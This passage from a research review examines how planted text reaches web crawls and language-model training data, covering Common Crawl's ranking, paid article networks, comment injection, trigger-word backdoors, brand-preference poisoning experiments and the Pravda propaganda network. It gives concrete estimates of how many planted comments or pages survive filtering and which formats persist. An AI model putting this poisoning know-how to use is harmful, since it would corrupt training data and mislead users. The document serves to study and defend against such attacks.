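Ostendorff also examined Common Crawl's actual coverage of 5,654,186 hosts, meaning the share of each host's known addresses that the crawler had fetched. The study compared this with the share of each host's fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was -0.08, which is close to no relationship. In six crawls from 2021 to 2024, it ranged from -0.057 to -0.151.

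This correlation shows that Common Crawl doesn't take a larger share of a host's pages when the text is better, so an attacker who improves the writing on a planted site can't expect more of it to be archived. It doesn't rule out that links bring in more pages, because coverage is a percentage. A site with nine known pages, all of them fetched, has full coverage, while a famous site with millions of addresses may have very little.

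Most hosts in the study were already almost fully crawled, so a higher limit would have added little.

Ostendorff estimates that the early 2024 crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched, assuming that unfetched pages resemble the fetched pages on the same hosts. About 62% of them were on just 369,534 hosts, and news publishers and scholarly archives were prominent among the neglected sites. Ostendorff doesn't treat this as a fault, because Common Crawl set out to collect a broad sample of the web for many uses.

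Both crawl simulations reused pages that Common Crawl already had. They didn't test how a crawler finds new sites, and Ostendorff trained no models on the results. A live crawl of this kind is listed as future work.

### What links and fluent text would then be worth

If Common Crawl or another collector adopted such a method, the effect on attackers would depend on the details. None of these studies tested that effect, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

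Links would still matter for discovery, because the crawler in *CRAW4LLM* finds a page only when a page it has already selected links to it. One such link is enough, and more would add nothing, because the score depends only on the text. The linking page must itself have scored well enough for the crawler to follow its links. The crawler would therefore not follow links from a link farm full of gibberish, but it might follow links from a private blog network that surrounds each one with several hundred readable words.

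Under Ostendorff's method, links would no longer buy depth. To get 20,000 planted pages archived, an operator would need three good ones in the sample instead of a better rank, without knowing which three the crawler would pick. If a share q of a site's pages scores well and the crawler picks at random, the chance that all three do is q³:

| Share of the site's pages that score well | Chance that all three sampled pages do |
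|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 86% |

A site with a few good articles in front of thousands of spam pages would therefore usually fail a text quality check, but one filled with fluent machine-written text would usually pass. Such text costs very little to produce.

Good writing already helps a page pass the quality filters applied after a crawl. If a crawler used similar classifiers to choose pages, good writing would also help a page get collected. Both stages would then work against crude spam but could favor carefully written propaganda.

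Sampling three pages from each of the 2.5 billion subdomains in the 2017 spam cluster would also take 7.5 billion fetches, more than three times the size of the November 2026 release. Common Crawl would therefore still need to choose which hosts to sample, and it could use its existing subdomain limits and link-based ranks to do so. Ostendorff suggests that a crawler could still use centrality to explore the web and use samples to decide how deep to go.

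Relying on the classifiers could also hurt honest sites. A crawler would take less from hosts in languages or styles that the classifiers score poorly, and the skipped pages would be missing for everyone who uses the archive. Ostendorff proposes reserving part of the budget for broad exploration, but hasn't tested how well that would work.

### How quickly new pages were found

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, October 2026) shows that search engines and AI services treat new pages differently depending on where the pages appear. The researchers studied data voids, which are search terms for which the web offers little or no information. They invented 56 harmless stories, such as a reason why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always painted red, and published one page about each.

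They divided the pages among three levels of visibility. Twenty went on a domain more than six years old that had links from other sites and that Google indexed automatically. Another 21 went on new addresses at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the researchers submitted these to Google by hand. The last 15 also went on new GitHub Pages addresses but were not submitted. Every site had a sitemap and a robots.txt file that allowed crawlers.

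Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within 48 hours. Crawlers associated with AI companies reached the pages on the old domain ten days after launch. GitHub ran the servers for the other two groups, so the researchers couldn't see crawler visits to those pages. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI crawlers find an old domain's pages sooner than a new one's.

After 25 days, Guerra and colleagues asked three AI services about every story, in three tones, and got 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it used the planted page, cited it or listed it as a source.

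| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain with links | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New address, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New address, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two groups of new addresses differ mainly in whether somebody submitted the pages to Google, which is free. Submission alone apparently raised the success rate from zero to 29% across the three services. The old domain did even better on Gemini and Sonar Pro, but not on ChatGPT. Its age, links and reputation all differed from those of the new addresses, so the experiment doesn't show what the links contributed. Each story also appeared at only one level of visibility, and some stories were much easier to plant than others.

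How the pages were written made less difference. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of the pages, but not the other ten, features that earlier research had linked to more citations, such as statistics and a summary near the top. They found no significant effect and could rule out a doubling of the odds. In a separate analysis using a set of difficult questions, ChatGPT was less likely to retrieve pages with keyword stuffing or polished prose. This is only an association, but it suggests that text written to score well with a quality classifier may have no advantage in live search.

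All of these successes came from retrieval. Guerra and colleagues excluded training from the study and invented the stories, so the services had to find them on the web. A visit from an AI company's crawler doesn't mean that the company added the page to a training corpus, because these companies also crawl for their search features. The researchers don't report whether Common Crawl archived any of the pages before the team took them offline.

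## Blogs, publishing platforms and comment sections

Common Crawl ranks whole domains, so a page on a large shared platform starts with the platform's rank. Anyone can open a free blog, post an article on a publishing site or comment on an article without buying a link. The text then competes with millions of other pages on the same domain for a place in the crawl, and the platform's owner decides whether crawlers may fetch it.

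### One blog among five million

Google's free blogging service, Blogger, gives each blog a subdomain of blogspot.com. In the 2021 web graph that Nagel used to look for link spam, Blogspot ranked 24th by harmonic centrality and had 5,176,495 known subdomains. If the bicycle-brake guide's author moves it from a new domain to a new Blogspot blog, the rank of the guide's domain rises from the bottom to 24th, at no charge.

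The blog has to share Blogspot's limits with all the others. In 2022 Common Crawl allowed a top domain at most 500,000 subdomains and 35 million addresses:

500,000 / 5,176,495 ≈ 0.097

35,000,000 / 5,176,495 ≈ 6.8

A crawl could therefore include at most about one known blog in ten. The address limit averaged about seven addresses per known blog, or 70 for each of the 500,000 blogs that fit. A new registered domain had its own limit of 1,000 addresses. One blog could in principle use up to 150,000 of Blogspot's addresses, but that would leave fewer for the others, so an operator with several hundred pages to plant may have had more room on a cheap domain of their own.

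The platform's rank also makes its blogs easier to discover, because the crawler always samples sitemaps or home pages from top-ranking domains. A link to a particular blog may still give it an advantage over the platform's other blogs by raising its pages' scores.

According to Common Crawl, Blogspot supplied more pages to its December 2025 release than any other domain, with 19.4 million from 243,824 blogs. This was about one in every 112 pages in the release, and more than four times as many as came from Wikipedia, which ranked second. Blog platforms still topped the list of domains in April 2026, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

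The 243,824 blogs are fewer than one in twenty of the subdomains known in 2021, and only about half of what the 2022 limit allowed. If that limit still applies, something else kept most of the other blogs out. Some may not exist. Nagel told Rémi (*Extract Domain Names from CommonCrawl*, 2023) that Common Crawl checks only the format of names it knows from links, so a deleted blog or a mistyped address can count as known. Foppiano counts 240.4 million hosts in the graph for May to July 2026. Of these, 74% are dangling nodes, which also include hosts that returned only an error. A live blog's chance of being included is probably better than one in twenty, but nobody appears to have measured it.

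Platforms also differ widely in how many pages Common Crawl takes from each site. The table gives figures for six platforms in the December 2025 release.

| Platform | Sites (hosts) | Pages | Pages per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogspot | 243,824 | 19,366,654 | 79 |
| Wix (wixsite.com) | 84,530 | 282,467 | 3 |
| Weebly | 72,113 | 304,279 | 4 |
| Substack | 41,284 | 266,305 | 6 |
| GitHub Pages | 26,018 | 292,857 | 11 |
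| Hatena Blog (hatenablog.com) | 4,580 | 542,559 | 118 |

Many sites on Wix and Weebly probably have only a few pages, so the low averages don't prove that the crawler misses many of their pages. The average archived Blogspot blog has slightly more pages than the average registered domain, which had 64 in the November 2026 release.

### What a free blog does for another site

A blog can also link to a site elsewhere. As with a hijacked subdomain, a link from any blog counts as a link from the whole domain once the crawler has archived the page. Under harmonic centrality, this gives the target at least about half of Blogspot's score, because a site that can reach Blogspot in d links can reach the target in at most d + 1, and 1/(d + 1) is at least half of 1/d.

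Search Engine Land's *Crawl data analysis of 2 billion links from 90 million domains* reports that in an earlier Common Crawl graph, the highest harmonic centrality of any domain was 30.0 million and the average was 10.0 million. It doesn't give Blogspot's score, but if that was 25 million, one link from a free Blogspot blog would have raised an unknown domain's score to at least 12.5 million, which is above average.

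Blogspot linked to 7.8 million domains in that graph, more than any other domain did, and each of those has at least the score that a Blogspot link alone provides. A site with no other links can at best tie with them, so it would probably rank below the top 7.8 million. By the earlier estimate from the 2022 limits, that position allows roughly 3,000 addresses at most, compared with 1,000 for an unknown domain. Once a site has a Blogspot link, an ordinary bought link would add little unless it came from a domain even closer to the centre of the web.

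### Platforms that turn the crawler away

WordPress.com, a blog host, ranked 18th in the 2021 graph and had 5.9 million known subdomains, ahead of Blogspot on both counts. But it isn't among the 500 domains with the most pages in the December 2025 release, so it must have supplied fewer than 78,000 pages, less than half a percent of Blogspot's total. Medium and Tumblr aren't in the top 500 either.

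The most likely reason is that WordPress.com blocks the crawler. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, announced in *Protecting User Choice* (2024) that both block "major AI platform crawlers" by default. The announcement doesn't name CCBot, so this explanation is an inference. It also covers only sites hosted on WordPress.com. Many other sites run the free WordPress software on their own domains, and their owners decide whether to block crawlers.

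Automattic also works directly with some AI companies and says it will share public posts only from sites that haven't opted out. A planted blog on WordPress.com might therefore reach those companies without any crawler visiting it.

Squarespace, a website builder, lets each customer decide whether to block AI crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the blocking setting adds a rule against CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, to the site's robots.txt file. Someone who wants the crawler to visit can leave the setting off. Most platforms seem to admit CCBot. SALT.agency, a marketing agency, checked 34 platforms that host other people's content for *Third party platforms are a risky foundation for your content moat* and found that seven blocked it.

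### Paid articles on three Chinese platforms

Some companies already pay for large numbers of articles on shared platforms. For *GEOHunter*, published in November 2026, researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor that sells visibility in AI answers. They found more accounts by checking what else the two accounts that published these articles had written, then searching the platforms for the other clients' names. They counted an account as part of the network if it wrote for several clients, copied other accounts' titles, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

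The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. About 51% of these were on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and 40% were on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. The rest were on 360kuai, which belongs to the operator of another search engine.

The researchers ordered only two of these articles themselves and inferred that the others were paid for. Only 11% name an identified client in the title. For the rest, the researchers relied on the title's format, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. The researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts their kind of search could reach, so the network may also be larger than they counted.

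These accounts have almost no human audience. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, and 68% of the main Bilibili accounts began with a paid article. Many of the accounts use names that sound like those of news outlets or experts. The vendor depends on search engines and AI assistants to find the articles, which no editor at the platform has to approve.

In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand. Many of them described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, to rank bicycle brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers.

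To measure this influence more broadly, the researchers asked nine assistants nine product questions in October 2026, usually three times each. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. Adding likely copies of those accounts' pages on other websites, and pages with a network account's byline, raises the share to 7.2%. Adding every page that names the relevant client raises it to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine reviews and news. The true share is probably between 4.5% and 20%.

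The choice of platform made a large difference to whether an account was cited. Among accounts that had written for the clients in these questions, 21% on Baijiahao (13 of 62) were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 1% on Bilibili (4 of 391). Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which has the same owner. Publishing more didn't seem to help. In a separate test with 14 clients, the number of articles a client had published in the previous year was unrelated to how often the assistants named it.

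All of this concerns retrieval. The researchers didn't examine whether any of the articles entered a crawl archive or a training corpus, and Common Crawl's figures suggest that many did not. The researchers collected 417,943 articles from the network's Bilibili accounts, including some that weren't promotional, and another 246,758 from Baijiahao. Bilibili isn't among the top 500 domains in Common Crawl's December 2025 release, so that release holds fewer than 78,000 Bilibili pages. The same release holds 117,802 pages from all of baidu.com, which includes Baijiahao. Other releases may hold more of the articles, and companies that own both a platform and an assistant could train on them without using Common Crawl.

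Curation might remove many of the archived articles. The most common title, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared with small variations 751 times on 215 accounts. If the articles themselves are just as similar, removing near-copies would eliminate most of them.

### Comments on other people's pages

A comment appears inside a page that somebody else wrote, so it can benefit from both the site's rank and the quality of the article above it. Graf and colleagues estimated each of the three probabilities in their inclusion formula for such comments:

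P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for comment systems and found comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second number, they replaced the comments on stored copies of web pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor that Dolma 3's developers used on these pages, and its output still contained 71.9% of the planted comments.

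Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters to the extracted pages:

| Filter | Share of remaining pages that passed |
|---|---|
| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| English language | 40.4% |
| Text quality | 47.1% |
| All three together | 5.5% |

The overall result is about 0.13% of Common Crawl, or roughly one page in 750. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section, about 74 million pages in the December 2025 release alone.

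For a smaller campaign, the 0.13% understates how effective comments might be, because it counts the many pages that have no comments, which an attacker can skip. Based on the other two numbers, about 4% of comments on pages that the crawler captures survive. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in their experiment. To get that many into a corpus, an attacker would need about 6,300 such comments or would have to try about 190,000 random pages.

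The attacker can also avoid most of the losses at the language filter by choosing English pages. If English pages are otherwise typical, this would raise the 0.13% to about 0.33%. Graf and colleagues suggest that corpora in less common languages may be easier to influence because they contain less competing text.

The wording of the comment mattered much less than the page around it, because Dolma 3's filters judge whole documents. Pages passed the filters 5.5% of the time with planted comments and 7.2% of the time with their original ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims, told it which ones the filters had removed and let it try again over several rounds, but survival did not increase significantly. The filters can't check facts. One page in this test had a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia,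 and it scored almost 300 times the quality threshold.

Real campaigns would face obstacles that the simulation left out. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted no comments on live websites. They confirmed only that comments could be posted and extracted on their own test copies of WordPress, set to allow anonymous comments. Moderators and spam filters on real sites would delete some comments before a crawler arrived, and a stored page doesn't show which defences the site uses.

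Many sites also require an account to comment. In another sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had forms that accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

A new comment also can't be collected until the crawler revisits the page, which may take a long time for an old article that rarely changes. The 5.5% figure applies only to Dolma 3's filters, and another developer's filters could keep more or fewer of the pages.

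### Why automated advertisements fail

Outsiders can also buy advertising space to put text on thousands of other people's sites at once. None of this text reaches the corpus, because the website sends only an empty container and a script, and Common Crawl never runs the script. When a reader's browser runs it, the script starts an auction among advertisers and fetches the winning advertisement.

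Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty containers, and none held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that ran the pages' scripts. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate document that the browser keeps isolated from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but this was only topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code.

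This test did not include sponsored articles. A publisher puts those directly into the page, so a crawler should store them like any other article. The same applies to the paid articles in *GEOHunter* and the posts on private blog networks.

### Which planted text survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues added four kinds to pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

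| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger word followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger word followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger word followed by a harmful answer | The trigger word | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

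The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but they had usually lost the trigger word meant to activate them. Paraphrasing preserves meaning and drops odd strings of characters, so it defends fairly well against hidden triggers but poorly against plain propaganda. Including the 65.3% lowers the overall probability for a claim about a brand from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

### From planted comments to a model's preferences

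Graf and colleagues then tested whether text like this changes a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, and mixed in short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

To measure the effect, they compared the probability each model assigned to a statement favouring the promoted company with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the two company names swapped. A model with no preference would assign the higher probability to the statement favouring the promoted company about half the time. The test used 20 new questions and answers for each pair of companies.

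They tested every model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
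|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text clearly worked. At the highest rate, the largest model favoured the promoted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Tuning removed most of this effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept 14%. For the largest model, that leaves two or three percentage points, which could be chance because there were so few test questions.

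The style of the planted text mattered only after tuning. Graf and colleagues tried a chat transcript, questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", and plain text without labels. At the highest rate, all three added 18 to 19 points to the largest model before tuning. After tuning, the chat transcript and the marked questions and answers each still added about two points, while the plain text had no effect. Plain text looks most like an ordinary comment and is the hardest of the three to filter out.

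At the lowest rate, the effect before tuning grew with the size of the model. One likely reason is that the researchers trained larger models on more text, so the same percentage meant more copies of the same 40 planted texts. If each text had about 50 tokens, it appeared about 13 times in the smallest model's training data and about 260 times in the largest model's. A real campaign might struggle to get that many copies into training data, because developers can remove repeated passages from otherwise different pages, as Olmo 3's did. The comment simulation included only a filter for duplicate documents.

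An attacker would need a very large number of comments to reach even the lowest rate in a full-sized corpus. In Olmo 3's main training stage, 0.001% of the tokens would be 59 million, or about 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. If 4% of comments survived, the attacker would need to post about 30 million on pages that the crawler captures.

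## Propaganda sites and crawler traps found in Common Crawl

Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments but posted none. Other researchers have searched Common Crawl for real examples of planted material, including Russian and Chinese propaganda and the nonsense that website owners deliberately serve to crawlers. They can do this because Common Crawl publishes an index and the stored pages. AI companies that run their own crawlers publish neither, so outsiders can't check how much of this material those crawlers collected.

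### The Pravda network

The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth". The sites only copy posts in bulk from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often with machine translation. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15.0 million articles from June 2023 to 28 October 2026 on 88 sites in 47 languages, including 2.4 million on the English-language site.

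The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for articles from the English site. According to its April 2026 report, *Pravda in the pipeline*, the archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Those 40,000 pages are a small part of what the site had published. CheckFirst's figures imply that the whole network had about 9.8 million articles by the end of 2025. If the English site's share was the same then as now, it had about 1.6 million articles, and Common Crawl had archived roughly one in forty. The pages are also a tiny part of the archive. Even if all of them were in the October 2025 release, they would make up about one page in 65,000.

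DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and its sitemap, which lists the articles for crawlers. A sitemap alone can't explain the increase, because Common Crawl samples sitemaps mainly from domains that already rank well. DFRLab suggests that the domain also became more valuable to the crawler around November 2024, but doesn't say why.

One possible reason is that the network changed its addresses. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes how the network first gave each target country its own domain. By June 2024 it had moved the country editions to subdomains of a single domain, and the old domains redirected there. Common Crawl ranks whole domains and records redirects as links, so links to any edition would now raise the shared domain's rank. That domain was still fairly new in November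 2024, which may help explain why the archive held only 37 articles.

### Unpaid links to the network

Many outside websites have also linked to the network. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, identified 919 that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025 (*Link by link*, 2025). Much of the network's growth in Common Crawl took place in the same period.

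ISD's analysts read one page linking to a Pravda article from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of the pages, including articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned the article's Russian origin but not the information operation, and only 3% explained what the network was. On the remaining 5%, the link was somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section.

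About 5% of the 303 sites had ties to the Russian state, but most appear to have had no connection with the network. According to ISD, the network publishes so much about Russia and Ukraine that writers find it when they look for sources. Nothing in ISD's findings suggests that anyone paid for the links.

Le Pochat and colleagues bought links that appeared on 406 domains. The Pravda network got links from more than twice as many sites. Some of these were leading news outlets, whose links can raise a domain's rank far more than links from a link seller.

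ISD points out that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the writer disputes the linked article. Common Crawl's web graph doesn't distinguish between friendly and critical links either, so fact-checkers who link to a Pravda article to refute it may raise the domain's rank.

Wikipedia's editors have also cited the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, found 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Most of the links led to an early site about Crimea rather than the newer country editions.

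Wikipedia marks its outgoing links "nofollow", but they very probably still count towards a domain's rank at Common Crawl. Because all language editions of Wikipedia share one domain, the 1,907 links count as at most one per Pravda domain, which is far fewer in total. Those links do come from one of the highest-ranked domains on the web, however.

Common Crawl publishes the ranks in every web graph, so comparing the domain's rank before and after November 2024 could show whether these links mattered. Neither DFRLab nor ISD reports making this comparison.

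### A much larger count

Nicolo Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, counted nearly two million documents in Common Crawl's 2024 data in *The Digital Poisoners*. DFRLab found almost nothing for that year, but the two counts don't contradict each other because they cover different sites and languages.

| | DFRLab | Brandizzi |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The English-language Pravda site | 306 domains |
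| Period | Up to November 2025 | 2013 to 2024 |
| Languages | English | Languages other than English |
| Result | About 40,000 pages in total | 1,966,501 documents in 2024 alone |

Brandizzi combined lists from DFRLab and Recorded Future, a security company, then searched 29.1 billion documents for the 306 domains. Brandizzi left out English documents because searching them would have needed too much computing power.

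The longer list probably includes older parts of the operation. VIGINUM (2024) describes a "historical" group of 147 news portals for Russian and Ukrainian readers, which dates back to 2013. The first country editions appeared in the summer of 2023, according to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, so they can't account for the 879,992 documents that Brandizzi counted for 2020.

About 34% of Brandizzi's documents are in Ukrainian and another 34% in Slovak, although the network's largest sites are in English, Spanish, French and German. The long-established Slovak daily *Pravda* and the independent Ukrainian news site *Ukrainska Pravda* are not part of the network. Brandizzi first searched for any address containing "pravda" and then switched to the list of domains. If news sites like these were on the list, they could account for much of the total, but the article doesn't include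 the list.

Brandizzi acknowledges in a footnote that the domains also carry legitimate news. Only about 2.68% of the documents were classified as "hardcore propaganda" when compared with typical propaganda phrases. If that share also applied to 2024, about 53,000 of that year's two million documents would fall into that category.

Domain lists can also understate the problem. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a common Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda domains missed most of the marked pages, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Counting pages by domain therefore measures how much the crawler took from certain publishers, which may differ greatly from the amount of propaganda in the archive.

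Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a training dataset that Nvidia built by filtering web text. The listed domains supplied 6,920 documents to its low-quality part (2 per million) and 21,998 to its high-quality part (30 per million). Some pages from these domains evidently pass quality filters, and many score well. The counts don't show whether these pages are propaganda written like news, which would be a problem, or ordinary newspaper articles, which would not.

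Other developers may remove such sites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

### Testing what a model has memorised

DFRLab also tested whether a model had been trained on archived propaganda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives and lacks the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is good evidence that the text was in the training data.

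| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | No |
| Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with the full text | Yes, in the examples reported |
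| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000, nearly all from after the model's training data ended | Not tested |

RT is a Russian state broadcaster, and the article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Reliable Russian News belongs to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish Chinese state media under other names.

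Common Crawl didn't capture the text of the Glassbridge articles because the sites add it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. DFRLab checked several stored copies and found no article text in any of them. The operators may never have noticed, since the sites look normal to visitors.

The same sites also carry press releases for paying customers, and these pages contain the text from the start. The model reproduced one of these releases almost word for word. It came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and promoted a documentary on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. When given a company's name, the model also output phone numbers and web addresses from commercial announcements.

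These press releases are the closest thing in the audit to a bought placement that reached a model. But a successful completion doesn't show which website the model learned the text from, because companies usually send a press release to many sites at once.

The RT result has the same weakness. DFRLab thinks the model could reproduce the article because Common Crawl had archived it 17 times, but deduplication would probably have reduced 17 copies of an unchanged page to one. Copies on other sites may be a better explanation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found RT articles republished verbatim by state-controlled or state-captured media in countries including Cambodia, Nigeria and Iran.

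A failed completion is even less informative, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it well enough to repeat it. DFRLab concludes from the Reliable Russian News test that archiving a page doesn't guarantee its use in training. That is true, but the test can't show whether Meta filtered the pages out or the model was trained on them and didn't memorise them.

DFRLab reports examples without saying how many articles it tried, so the success rate is unknown. It also didn't test whether the memorised text affected the model's answers to ordinary questions. A model might be able to reproduce the RT article and still contradict its claim when a user asks about it.

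The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the large increase in archived Pravda pages. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore depends on RT and the press releases. For the English-language Pravda articles, the audit shows only that Common Crawl archived them.

### Is AI training the network's aim?

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models will absorb it. The group argues that the Pravda network was probably built for machines because it seems badly suited to people. The network's sites had no search function, and their pages often had broken layouts. The American edition received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The typical Telegram channel linked from the sites had eight subscribers.

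The report also describes two other possible motives, which could apply at the same time. The network may want to saturate the web so that people and other websites come across its articles, or it may want to make a claim more believable by having readers see it in several places.

The sites' small readership is good evidence that they weren't built mainly for direct visitors, but it doesn't show that they were built for AI training. Search engines also use crawlers, and a sitemap helps those crawlers as much as it helps Common Crawl's. VIGINUM (2024) notes that search promotion is one of TigerWeb's main services. The older Russian and Ukrainian portals predate ChatGPT by years, so the operators had reasons other than AI to run news sites in bulk.

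Some accounts have confused training with retrieval. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to its questions. Meduza's article on the study, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but the headline refers to training data.

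*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, disputes NewsGuard's conclusion. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for asking about obscure claims, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers, of which 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34 answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to equally narrow questions that the researchers wrote to match Pravda stories.

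The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find no better source, not because of successful grooming. This explanation is convincing for retrieval, but the study is weak evidence about training. Common Crawl had archived hardly any English-language Pravda articles before November 2024, so chatbots in use the following April had little opportunity to learn from them there. A low success rate also doesn't show what the operators intended. They could even choose neglected topics on purpose, and the researchers note that people can create these gaps in coverage.

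Later studies also find that models' answers depend heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI's researchers had deliberately chosen topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the 2026 Latvian election. In Russian conversations, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, while most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on topics with plenty of coverage, so a lack of better sources can't explain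 all citations of Russian propaganda. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

The most direct evidence of intent comes from 73 internal documents that Bloomberg obtained from a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, a company under American, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents describe websites meant to attract search traffic and influence chatbots. One proposal for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three sites resembling Wikipedia went online before the hosting company blocked them.

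These documents make it more plausible that the Pravda network's operators also want to influence AI answers. No similar documents have emerged from the network itself, and the public evidence doesn't show whether its operators care about AI training in particular. Common Crawl archived the 40,000 pages regardless of the motive.

### Crawler traps and poisoned text

Some website owners want AI crawlers to collect bad text. They may object to companies using their work for training, or to the load that crawlers put on their servers. A crawler trap, also called a tarpit, serves a crawler an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. A data-poisoning service supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

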